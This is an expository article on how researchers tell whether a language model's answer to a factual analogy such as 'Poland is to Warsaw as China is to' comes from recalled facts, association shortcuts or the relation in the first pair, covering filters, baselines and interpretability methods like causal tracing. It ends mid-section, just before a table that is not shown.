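# Recalled Fact or Applied Relation: How to Tell What Produced a Language Model's Answer to a Factual Analogy

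## What it means to recall a fact or to apply a relation

A factual analogy is a prompt of the form "A is to B as C is to" whose missing last term is a fact about C. For example, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word) will usually complete "Poland is to Warsaw as China is to" with "Beijing". The relation in the first pair, Poland and Warsaw, is capital-of, which links a subject, the country, to an object, the city. A person solving the analogy works out that relation and applies it to China. A language model may do the same, or it may produce "Beijing" without using the first pair, just because that word often appears near "China" in its training text.

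Psychologists faced the same ambiguity with children long before language models existed. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, use the example "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to". Adults map the relation and say "chicken coop", while young children often say "egg", the word that goes with chicken. The answer shows which method was used, but with Warsaw and China both methods lead to the same word, so a test score cannot separate them. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with college students on several kinds of analogy, including four-term verbal ones, and took its strong results as evidence of an emergent ability to reason by analogy. Part of their case rested on digit puzzles invented for the study, which, unlike questions about capital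 cities, could not be answered from memory.

### Where "Beijing" can come from

The simplest explanation is an association shortcut, in which training has tied "Beijing" to "China" so firmly that the model would complete "China is to" with "Beijing" even without the first pair. To see how well models do by association alone, Johnson and colleagues removed the first pair from the items of a Dutch test for schoolchildren and kept the five answer options. Eight models still solved between 28% and 62% of the items, where guessing would yield 20%. But adults solved 57% without the first pair, and adults can certainly map relations. So a model that can solve an item by association may still have used the first pair when it had the full prompt.

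Alternatively, the model uses the relation in the first pair. The pair does not name this relation, so the model would have to identify one, or some mixture of several, before applying it to China. Warsaw is both the capital of Poland and its largest city, and under "largest city" the right completion for China would be "Shanghai". If the prompt were changed to "Poland is to zloty as China is to", a model that applies the relation should switch to "yuan", while a model that uses only the shortcut should still answer "Beijing".

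Copying only comes into play when the answer already stands in the prompt, perhaps in an earlier worked example or in a passage about China. Language models do contain components that copy: *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) points to "induction heads", which repeat tokens from earlier in the text and help a model continue a pattern. The bare Warsaw prompt has no "Beijing" to copy, which makes it a cleaner example than most. (It does have a "Warsaw", and a copying component could push the model towards repeating that.)

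More than one of these may contribute to the same answer. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) cites earlier findings that several mechanisms add up to produce a recalled fact. A model could answer "Beijing" because the shortcut and the relation both make that answer more likely.

### What "retrieval versus computation" runs together

Retrieval versus computation is a convenient name for the contrast, but it covers three questions that have separate answers.

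A model's answer can come from its weights, the numbers fixed by training, or from the prompt. Researchers test which source the model uses by writing prompts that contradict what it has memorised. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) wrote prompts that first state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. Across 31 models and some 47,000 such prompts, the models gave the memorised capital about 30% of the time on average, and larger models tended to give it more often. The rate also depended on wording. In one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing a question-and-answer format with a sentence that begins "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate by 95 percentage points, so it makes little sense to describe a model as generally relying on its memory or generally relying on its prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) describes this kind of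 conflict as a competition between two processes inside the model, one favouring the fact and the other the false statement. In an analogy, the two sources can also work together, with the relation coming from the prompt and the fact from the weights.

Another question is whether the first pair affects the answer. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls it a shortcut when a model gets the right answer with B missing, or with the whole first pair missing. Its example is "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". A model that says "George Orwell" after "1984 is to" alone did not need the first pair. Outputs are enough to settle this question, but they don't show how the model gets from *1984* to Orwell.

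That leaves the question of whether the step from subject to object is an operation that works the same way for many subjects, or a link specific to this one. The difference is slippery, and a little algebra helps. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, explain how a single matrix can store many facts. Represent each country by a vector $k_i$ (a key) and its capital by a vector $v_i$ (a value), and add up one product per fact:

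$$M = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

If the keys all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, then multiplying $M$ by the key for China makes every term vanish except China's, and the result is exactly the vector for Beijing. (If the keys overlap, the matrix can hold more facts, but with some error.) In a limited sense this is one operation for all countries, since the model always multiplies by $M$. But $M$ contains a separate term for each country. Subtracting China's term removes the link to Beijing and leaves the link between Poland and Warsaw intact. If a country has no term in $M$ and its key is perpendicular to the others, multiplying $M$ by that key gives zero.

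A relational operation in the fuller sense would use something that the vectors for countries have in common, not such a list, so it should also work for countries that were not used to fit it.

The three answers can combine in ways that the word "shortcut" doesn't distinguish. Suppose a model responds to any country name followed by "is to" with the capital. This is a shortcut by the definition of Lee and colleagues, because the first pair has no effect, but the step from country to capital may well be general. A model could also use the relation and still look up its answer, if the first pair makes it favour capitals over currencies but its weights store China and Beijing as an isolated entry.

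### Why a capital takes both

Finding a country's capital means both applying a relation and recalling a fact. A regular plural can be formed by a rule alone, since adding an "s" works for a newly invented noun as well as for "cat". No rule turns "China" into "Beijing", because Beijing became the capital through historical events, so a model has to learn the pairing from text. Even a general capital-of operation therefore needs information specific to China, and it can at most select the capital from what the model has stored about the country.

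Storage is not sufficient either. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports an experiment on small models that learned capitals, currencies and other facts as plain statements. Two versions of a model received identical training on these target facts. Earlier, one version had seen a set of other facts only as statements, while the other had seen them in five different forms. Both versions could complete the target statements about capitals, with 98% and almost 100% accuracy. When prompted for the same capitals in a list format, the statement-only version got 0.2% right and the five-form version got 97%. Both had the capitals in their weights, but the five-form version had apparently learned a way of retrieving facts that also worked for facts it had never seen in that format. So what most people would call plain recall seems to include something much like a general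 operation. It is less clear how much of this applies to Beijing, since ordinary training text mentions well-known capitals in many forms.

### How a transformer arrives at the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To get there it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, at each position in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. Gemma-3-4B-it, the small Google model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, use in their experiments, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. At the bottom, the vector at "China" holds little more than the identity of the word. Each layer then adds to it:

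$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the vector at one position after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the contribution of that layer's attention heads, and $m^{l}$ is the contribution of its feed-forward layer, which operates on the vector after attention has added its part. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum of contributions, one can split the score for "Beijing" into the shares that individual components contributed directly, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out.

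Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, passes it through a learned matrix and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Because a head draws only on the current and earlier positions, nothing about China can reach the vector at "Warsaw". The vector at "China" can take in the first pair, and the vector at the final "to", from which the model predicts its answer, can take in the whole prompt.

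A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of it as a key-value memory, in which each unit responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. This memory closely resembles the matrix $M$ above, and the interpretation is one reason researchers looking for stored facts so often start with the feed-forward layers.

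### Tools for reading and for intervening

The logit lens applies the model's final readout directly to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. It shows which word the vector currently favours, such as whether "Beijing" is the top word by layer 20. In early layers the results are often gibberish, because the vectors are not yet in the coordinates that the readout uses. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. Before applying the readout, it multiplies the vector by a matrix that records how a small change at that layer affects the model's final vectors, averaged over many texts.

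Probing means training a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict some property from internal vectors. One could record the vector at B in a thousand analogies, label each with its relation, train the classifier on half of them and test it on the rest. A good score indicates that the relation is easy to extract from the vectors, but it can also mean that the classifier has learned the task itself. To guard against this, researchers train a second classifier on randomised labels and compare the two.

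Patching replaces an internal vector in one run with a vector from another. In the procedure described in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers run the model on one prompt and save its internal values, run it on a second prompt, then repeat the second run with one saved value swapped in and see how the output changes. For example, Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, takes the vector at the last position of a prompt about the language of France and inserts it into a prompt about the capital of France. If the model now outputs "French", the vector may have carried over either the relation or the word "French" itself. To tell which, Agarwal repeats the transplant with a vector from a prompt about the language of Japan. The model should still output "French" if the vector carries the relation, but "Japanese" if it carries the answer.

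Ablation removes a component, typically by setting its output to zero or to an average over many prompts, to find out what the model can no longer do. Ferrando and colleagues warn that setting an output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that other components sometimes compensate for the removed one, which makes an important component look dispensable.

Attention knockout is narrower because it only blocks one position from attending to another at chosen layers. In the running example, suppose we block the final "to" from attending to "Warsaw" and the model still answers "Beijing". This is weak evidence that the model didn't use the first pair, because information about Warsaw may have reached the final "to" through the vector at "China".

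### Information present and information used

The logit lens and probing read a model's internal vectors without changing them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a vector may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe will detect that information as readily as any other.

Zahedi and colleagues give a good demonstration with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which their model completes correctly with "Austin". Through the Jacobian lens, "Texas" is readable in two places, at "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the last position from layer 23. On a chart of lens readings the two look alike. The experimenters then edited the vectors, taking out the component that corresponds to one state and putting in the component for another. At the city's position, this led the model to name the new state's capital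 in 92% of 40 test pairs. At the last position it did so in at most 8%. The "Texas" at the last position is not inert, since swapping it for "California" makes the model answer "California". It just isn't what the model computes the capital from. (A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the edit may have missed the form in which the model holds the information. Here the successful edit at "Dallas" carries most of the weight.)

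The same caution applies to the relation in an analogy. If a probe detects capital-of in the vector at "Warsaw", that shows the vector carries the relation. To show that the answer "Beijing" depends on it, researchers have to change the relation at that position, for instance to currency-of, and find that the model now answers "yuan".

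## Choosing analogies whose answer depends on the first pair

To find the step where a model applies the capital-of relation from Poland and Warsaw to China, a researcher needs an analogy in which that step happens. If the model would complete "China is to" with "Beijing" even without the first pair, the step may not happen. The researcher therefore has to choose the analogies before studying the model's internal vectors, mostly by ruling out other ways of reaching the right answer.

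### From 50,000 analogies to 1,000

Lee and colleagues took their word pairs from AnalogyKB, a very large database that groups pairs by relation, with *Persuasion* and Jane Austen under author-of alongside *1984* and George Orwell. They got from these pairs to their test items in five steps:

1. They dropped relations that allow several answers, such as "interested in", and relations whose answers change over time, such as "head of state".
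2. They combined pairs that share a relation into 50,000 analogies.
3. They checked that the model knew both facts by having it complete "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is".
4. They gave the model two shortened prompts, "Persuasion is to as 1984 is to" and "1984 is to", and dropped the analogy if the model still came up with "George Orwell".
5. They sorted the remaining analogies by whether the model completed the full prompt correctly, and sampled 500 correct and 500 incorrect cases.

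Steps 3 to 5 depend on the model, so each of the three models in the study has its own test set. The filters left 1,733 analogies for Llama-2-13B, 1,753 for Gemma-7B and 2,600 for Qwen2.5-14B, about 3.5% to 5% of the original 50,000. Lee and colleagues don't give a separate count for each filter, so it is unclear whether missing knowledge or the shortcut removed more analogies.

Dropping relations with several or changing answers simplifies grading, because a completion that differs from the database is then usually wrong. There are exceptions because "official language of" was kept, and Switzerland has more than one official language. Dropping these relations also limits the results to relations with a single, stable answer, which excludes much of what a model learns about the world, such as what a country exports or what a person was interested in.

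The knowledge check separates two kinds of failure. A model that completes the *1984* analogy with the wrong name may have failed to apply author-of, or it may lack the fact that Orwell wrote the book, and only the first failure is evidence about analogies. Lee and colleagues exclude an analogy if the model "fails to answer both queries correctly", which could mean that it misses at least one or that it misses both. Their purpose requires excluding the analogy after even one miss, since a model that lacks the fact about Orwell can't be tested on that item. The check also uses only one wording per fact. The experiment with capitals in list format showed that a model can store a fact but be unable to produce it in a particular format, so the check probably excludes some facts that the model has stored.

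Of the filters, the shortcut filter most limits what the results cover, because it removes the facts most firmly associated with their subjects. If a model outputs "Beijing" after "China is to", that item is dropped, and Paris and Tokyo probably are too. The remaining facts are ones the model can produce in answer to a direct question but not from the subject alone. The experiments that Lee and colleagues then ran inside the models cover only these facts. Evidence that a model uses the relation for them would not establish that it also does so for Beijing, where plain retrieval was the most plausible explanation to begin with.

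The filter also lowers measured accuracy, because it removes many of the items that the models were most likely to get right. This helps explain why the three models got only between 43% and 57% of the remaining analogies right, even though they had just gotten the underlying facts right.

The filter lets some shortcuts through, too. "1984 is to" reads like the start of a sentence about a year, and "Persuasion is to as 1984 is to" isn't grammatical. A model may fail to produce "George Orwell" after these prompts because some other kind of text seems more likely to follow, then produce it by association once the full analogy makes clear that a single term should come next. The filter also checks only the model's top answer. If "George Orwell" is a close second after "1984 is to", any first pair that ends in a person's name could make it the top answer, even if the model hasn't identified the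 relation as author-of. So a surviving item shows that the first pair affected the output, but not that the model used the relation.

### Swapping the relation

One way to avoid these problems is to change the first pair from "Poland is to Warsaw" to "Poland is to zloty". This changes the relation but keeps C as China, so only a model that uses the first pair should change its answer from "Beijing" to "yuan". Both prompts are well-formed analogies, and the test works even for facts as strongly associated as China and Beijing, which the shortcut filter would discard. The model must know both China's capital and its currency, so both facts need a knowledge check.

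It helps to compare probabilities as well as top answers. The table below gives invented probabilities of "Beijing" and "yuan" for three hypothetical models. The last column shows the factor by which the odds of "Beijing" against "yuan" fall when "zloty" replaces "Warsaw".

| Hypothetical model | After "Warsaw" pair: Beijing / yuan | After "zloty" pair: Beijing / yuan | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
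| Association only | 90% / 1% | 90% / 1% | 1 (no change) |
| Mostly relation | 90% / 1% | 5% / 80% | 1,440 |
| Relation and strong association | 96% / 0.2% | 60% / 30% | 240 |

For the last model, "Beijing" is 96 / 0.2 = 480 times as likely as "yuan" after the Warsaw pair and 60 / 30 = 2 times as likely after the zloty pair. Changing the first pair therefore changes this ratio by a factor of 480 / 2 = 240. That is a very large effect, but the association with China is just strong enough to outweigh it, so the model answers "Beijing" both times. Anyone who counted only answers would mistake this for a pure case of association.

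A switch to "yuan" is not conclusive either. The word "zloty" could make currency words in general more likely, and the model could then pick China's currency without using the relation between the zloty and Poland. A stricter swap changes the relation but keeps the same kind of answer. The answer to "Turkey is to Ankara as China is to" is "Beijing", the capital, whereas the answer to "Turkey is to Istanbul as China is to" is "Shanghai", the largest city. Both first pairs end in a city, so a cue that the answer is a city doesn't help the model choose between Beijing and Shanghai.

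### Where the baseline comes from

Testing an analogy without its first pair is an older idea than large language models. It comes from research on word vectors, where each word has one fixed vector regardless of the sentence around it. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that simple arithmetic on these vectors could solve analogies. To find the capital of China, for example, the method subtracts the vector for Poland from the vector for Warsaw, adds the vector for China, and picks the word nearest to the result. Many researchers took the high scores as a sign that the vectors represent a relation as a consistent difference.

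Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested how much of this success depended on the first pair. His simplest baseline ignores A and B and returns the word nearest to C. (It is called "ONLY-B" because his notation uses b for C.) For plurals, as in "banana is to bananas as cat is to", it got 70% right, even though plurals can be formed by a rule. The vector for "cats" is close to the vector for "cat", so almost any small step from "cat" ends up there. Linzen then subtracted the difference between A and B instead of adding it, which moves the result the wrong way, and this still solved 45% of the plurals. This is the closest test in his paper to a relation swap, because it changes what the first pair contributes and checks whether the answer changes too.

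Another of his baselines drops only A and looks for a word close to both B and C. It did better than using C alone in ten of the 14 categories. This raises the same worry for word vectors as "zloty" did, that B shows what kind of word to look for and A plays no part.

In Linzen's study, the vector arithmetic solved 90% of the items that went from a well-known capital to its country, as in "Athens is to Greece", but 53% when the same items were reversed. If the difference between capital and country vectors were consistent, the arithmetic should work equally well in both directions. Across categories, the changes in accuracy on reversal correlated with changes in the C-only baseline (0.72), which suggests that much of the gap depends on which words happen to lie near C.

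Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated this kind of analysis on 98,000 questions covering 40 relations. The difference between A and B was typically so small that adding it to C left the result closer to C than to any other word. The arithmetic only appeared to work because researchers normally exclude A, B and C as answers, which leaves the next nearest word. Accuracy was therefore highest where D was already close to C. Excluding those words also makes some questions impossible to answer, such as "snow is to white as sugar is to", where the right answer, "white", is already in the prompt. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by algebraically splitting the correct answer's score into separate terms. The largest term is the similarity between C and D, which doesn't involve the first pair.

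The first pair still helped in all three sets of vectors that Linzen tested. The full arithmetic beat the C-only baseline by 33 to 42 percentage points overall. The set with the lowest total score had the largest advantage over the baseline, so by this measure it had the best evidence of a consistent relation. Linzen recommended reporting the C-only baseline next to every analogy score.

*BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021) notes that baselines not given the input pair were often competitive on word-vector tests, and uses analogies from educational tests instead. But these have a similar weakness. According to Johnson and colleagues, hiding one word of each candidate answer pair lowered the scores of the transformer models BERT and RoBERTa by only 10 to 15 percentage points on analogies from the SAT, an American college admission test.

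### Children, adults and eight models

Of the studies discussed here, the Dutch study by Johnson and colleagues uses the C-only baseline on language models most extensively. Its 872 verbal analogies came from an online learning game, where 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had solved them. All five answer options were associated with C, so a child who chose by association could easily pick a wrong one. The researchers removed 17 faulty items and gave the rest to eight language models. They also tested 120 adults.

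With the full prompt, the best models did about as well as the adults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 86% right, GPT-4o 85% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 84%, while GPT-3 got 55%. With only C and the answer options, the three best models still solved around 60%. The researchers then removed the items each model had solved this way and scored it on the rest, as Lee and colleagues do in their shortcut filter.

| Model | All items, full prompt | Items left after the filter | Full prompt, items left | 12-year-olds on the same items |
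|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 343 | 80% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 359 | 76% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 321 | 73% | 40% |
| Aya | 67% | 435 | 54% | 49% |
| Command-R | 57% | 494 | 50% | 53% |

Claude got 80% right on the 343 items where association had just failed it, which suggests that it did not solve these analogies purely by association. One can calculate from the published figures that, with the full prompt, Claude solved about 90% of the items that the filter removed, so having a workable shortcut raised its score by about ten points. For Aya, an open multilingual model, the same calculation gives about 80% on the removed items and 54% on the others, a much larger gap. Some of that gap could reflect difficulty, since items that can be solved without the first pair may be easier in general.

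The youngest children's scores suggest that the filter picks out the right kind of item. Seven-year-olds scored 15% on the items left over for Claude and 10% on those left over for Gemini, when guessing would have given them 20%. Something therefore drew them to wrong answers, as one would expect if young children rely on association and association misleads on these items.

Other results also point to association, at least in the weaker models. Someone who relies on association will find an item harder when a wrong option is closer in meaning to C than the right one is. Children and every model except Claude scored lower on such items. After the filter, this effect was no longer detectable in Gemini, GPT-4o or XLM-V, but it persisted in the other models. However, when a model chose a wrong option, it was often not the one that most children had chosen. The errors of Gemini and GPT-4o somewhat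 resembled those of adults, but this is weak evidence because only four adults had solved each item.

The study first appeared as a 2023 preprint, with six older models, 622 items and a much stronger conclusion. Stevenson, ter Veen and colleagues (2023), largely the same team, wrote that the models "tend to solve verbal analogies by association with C like children do", and presented this as evidence against emerging analogical reasoning. In one experiment, they took items that both GPT-3 and XLM-V had solved in two different arrangements of the words, but not from C alone, and replaced the wrong options with words associated with the last term in the prompt. On the 34 items that remained after further checks, GPT-3's accuracy fell to 38% and XLM-V's to 29%. This is a large drop for items the models had seemed to solve reliably. But 34 items is very few, and some decline is expected on a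 retest of items chosen because the models got them right.

The published version still concludes that the models rely heavily on association, but adds that association does not fully explain their performance. The newer models are the obvious reason for this change, which the figures for Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini support. Even "rely heavily" is somewhat stronger than the C-only scores justify, because adults, who certainly map relations, solved almost as many items from C alone as the best models did.

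According to a footnote in the preprint, GPT-4 solved more than 70% of the items from C alone. The researchers suspected that the items had leaked into its training data, because they had already tested GPT-3 and ChatGPT on them several times. A high C-only score can therefore result from test items in the training data rather than from a general association between two words.

The Dutch results are also limited as evidence about factual analogies, because many of the items concern everyday meanings, such as "lawyer is to defending as teacher is to educating", rather than facts about named things. The percentages don't carry over to open prompts either, because choosing among five options is easier than producing "Beijing" from the whole vocabulary.

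### Letters and symbols as a control

An experimenter can rule out a stored association more thoroughly by using items for which none could exist. In a letter-string analogy, "a b" changes to "a c", and the solver has to change "g h" in the same way, to "g i". The solver needs to know only the order of the alphabet, and the experimenter can replace even that with an invented order.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, gave such puzzles to 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four language models. The puzzles used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a made-up alphabet of keyboard symbols, each shown in full and in order. Adults scored 88%, 91% and 89% on the three alphabets, and children 62%, 66% and 67%, so the unfamiliar alphabets were no harder for people. GPT-4o fell from 85% on Latin to 63% on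 Greek and 48% on symbols, and Llama-3.1 405B fell from 79% to 74% to 27%. These models date from 2024 and are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are out of date, but the disagreement over what such a drop means is less dated.

Hodel and West, and separately Lewis and Mitchell, found that GPT models did worse on analogies that used a shuffled alphabet. They took this as a sign that the models solved ordinary analogies because those resembled their training text. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) offer another explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, a reply that first appeared in 2024. To find the letter two places after "k" in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to locate positions in a list, and language models of that period were bad at counting. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the shuffled problems, but did about as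 well as the human participants when it could write and run code. It used the code only to turn letters into positions, and did so without being instructed to. The same system solved 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from the code.

This is good evidence that a model can score low on shuffled alphabets for reasons other than failing to grasp the relation. It doesn't settle how GPT-4 solves the rest of the puzzle, because converting letters to positions turns an unfamiliar alphabet into ordinary numbers, which were common in its training text. Webb and colleagues accept this description but argue that people also solve hard problems by restating them in a familiar form.

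Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which symbols come one or two places before or after a given one, which bears on the counting explanation. Llama did badly on this with the symbol alphabet, just as it did on the analogies, so trouble with positions could explain both results. Claude 3.5 named the neighbours about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score dropped from 68% on Latin to 46% on symbols, so something other than finding the neighbour must have gone wrong. Claude may have had trouble combining two rules in one item, such as moving to the next letter and doubling it.

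Results on letter strings tell us only a limited amount about Warsaw and Beijing, because letter strings rule out recalled facts by removing meaning. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2026), a review of the field, separates symbolic analogies, which contain patterns but generally no meaning, from analogies between words, where the solver has to know the terms and how they relate. If a model solves letter strings in an alphabet invented for the test, it can extract a relation from one example and apply it to something it has never seen. That makes it harder to argue that the model could not do the same with capital-of. But the model has no remembered answers for the invented alphabet, whereas it can recall "Beijing" from "China" alone, so it may not need the first pair even if it is able to use it.

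Failure on letter strings is even less predictive of failure on factual analogies. The model has to construct a relation like "two places later in this list of symbols" on the spot and then calculate the answer, whereas capital-of appears many times in its training data and the answer is a stored fact. A model could fail on the symbols and still correctly change its answer from "Beijing" to "yuan" when "zloty" replaces "Warsaw" in the first pair.

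## Telling a recalled fact from a guess, a surface cue or a copied word

After working out from "Poland is to Warsaw" that it needs a capital, a model still has to find China's, and answering "Beijing" doesn't prove that it recalled a stored fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden" because it has stored where she was born, or because her name looks Swedish. The same cue is available in the analogy "Frédéric Chopin is to Poland as Astrid Lindgren is to". The model could correctly identify the relation as country of birth, and so pass any relation swap, but then guess the country from her name.

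Saynova and colleagues responded to two influential studies of how models recall facts. Both studies had treated a correct answer as a recalled one.

### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of patching that looks for the internal vectors on which a factual answer depends. It takes three runs of the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown":

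1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of "The Space Needle". The model loses much of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved vector, at one position and one layer, and measure how much of the probability returns.

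Meng and colleagues repeated the third run for each position and layer, using 1,000 facts and GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Late-layer vectors at the final position also mattered, as expected, because the model reads its answer from there, but the effect at the subject was a new finding. When a prompt opens with the subject, the vector at "Needle" can't contain anything about the question, because attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens. So anything the model retrieves there can't depend on which fact the prompt asks for.

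When the researchers restored only a feed-forward layer's contribution at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. They proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the final position. They also rewrote single facts in one such feed-forward layer, and the model then ranked the new object above the old one in 96% of paraphrased prompts. The editing result is weaker evidence for their proposal than it looks, because Hase and colleagues later found that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit, as Kowshik and Feucht describe.

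*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how the answer gets from the subject to the final position. It applied attention knockout to 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking the final position from attending to the subject, for nine layers at a time, cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject, so the final position apparently receives "is owned by" first and the information about Beats Music afterwards.

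Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the subject's vector contains by then, and measured what share of its top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Setting the output of early feed-forward layers to zero reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

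Attention became important at the last step. In 68% of the prompts, at least one attention layer added to the final position a vector whose top token was the model's eventual answer. That token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention picked out one fact among many rather than just carrying over the subject's most prominent association.

In this account, the model gathers many facts about the subject, brings the relation to the final position, and uses the relation to select one of the facts. This resembles the idea that a capital-of operation selects the capital from what the model has stored about a country. In the Warsaw analogy, the model would have to get the relation from the first pair, because there is no phrase like "is owned by" to express it.

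The roles of attention and feed-forward layers in recall may differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than feed-forward layers do.

### Correct answers that may not be recalled

The 1,209 prompts come from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of about 22,000 facts. Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 of them, or 42%, as likely to rest on a surface cue. The wording of the prompt suggested the answer in 335 cases, the person's name did in 155, and both did in 20. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" with "Italy", and it also associates that name with Italy when asked where the name is common.

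About 365 prompts concern subjects with so few Wikipedia page views that the model had probably not memorised the fact, and 172 of these are also among the 510. Only 478 prompts passed both checks. Some of those could still be lucky guesses, because the researchers needed several wordings of each fact to detect guessing and CounterFact has only one. Eight prompts contain "not". One of them is "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", for which the data set counts "medicine" as correct.

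A flag means that a cue was available, but the model may have known Angeli's citizenship anyway. The 510 therefore estimates how many answers don't need recall, not how many were produced without it.

### Three checks and four kinds of answer

To get cleaner cases, Saynova and colleagues created PRISM, a procedure for building a separate test set for each model. They first posted the paper in October 2024 and published it in July 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. PRISM covers seven relations, including place of birth, citizenship and capital-of, and applies three criteria to each answer.

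The answer must complete a fact. A prompt about a birthplace has to yield a place, so continuations like "the" or "a" don't count.

The answer must also be stable across paraphrases. The researchers ask the same question in at least five wordings, such as "was born in" and "is originally from", and call an answer confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five of them. If it appears for only one wording, they call it a guess.

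The last criterion is that the answer should not depend on a surface cue. Three filters look for cues:

- The lexical filter checks whether the answer is part of the subject, as in "Limanaga, the capital city of", which one model completes with "Lim".
- The name filter gives the model the text "[name] is a common name in the following country:" and checks whether the answer is among its top ten continuations.
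- The prompt filter replaces the subject with a pronoun. If "She was born in" already has the answer in its top ten, the full prompt may not need the subject at all.

Saynova and colleagues supplement the filters with Wikipedia page views, because earlier work found that models are more likely to know facts about subjects whose pages get more visits. They treat a subject with more than 1,000 views as probably memorised. For the cue-based answers, they invented the subjects with a name generator, so the model could not have memorised their citizenship.

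| Kind of answer | How the researchers collected it | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences that continue with an ordinary word | "Benjamin later joined a number of": "other" |
| Guesswork | Little-known real subjects, answer found for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects, confident answer, exactly one type of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": "Japan" |
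| Exact fact recall | Well-known real subjects, confident and correct answer, no cue found | "Palermo is the capital of": "Sicily" |

### The traces that each kind leaves

Saynova and colleagues then repeated causal tracing on each set separately. Because the model gives some answers a much higher probability than others, they measured the share of the lost probability that a restored vector brings back:

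$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If noise lowers the probability of an answer from 50% to 10% and restoring one vector raises it to 30%, that vector recovers half of the loss.

Only exact recall showed the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had found, in the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. For guesswork and generic continuations, the late layers at the final position mattered most. For heuristics recall, no single position was decisive. The two Llama 2 models in the study gave similar results. These results support the original hypothesis about where recall happens, arguably more strongly than the original data did, because the peak disappears when there is no fact to recall.

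But it also shows that the peak is weak evidence about any individual answer. The researchers combined 330 cases of exact recall with 340 of heuristics recall and 330 of guesswork, and the average still had the peak. If restoring a vector raised the answer's probability by 30 points in a third of the items and had no effect on the others, the average increase would be 10 points, slightly more than the 8.7 that Meng and colleagues reported. Saynova and colleagues show that a mixture could have produced the earlier result, but they don't claim that it did.

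Attention knockout also separated the four kinds. The table shows the approximate size of the largest drop in the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer when the final position could not attend to the subject or to the other words.

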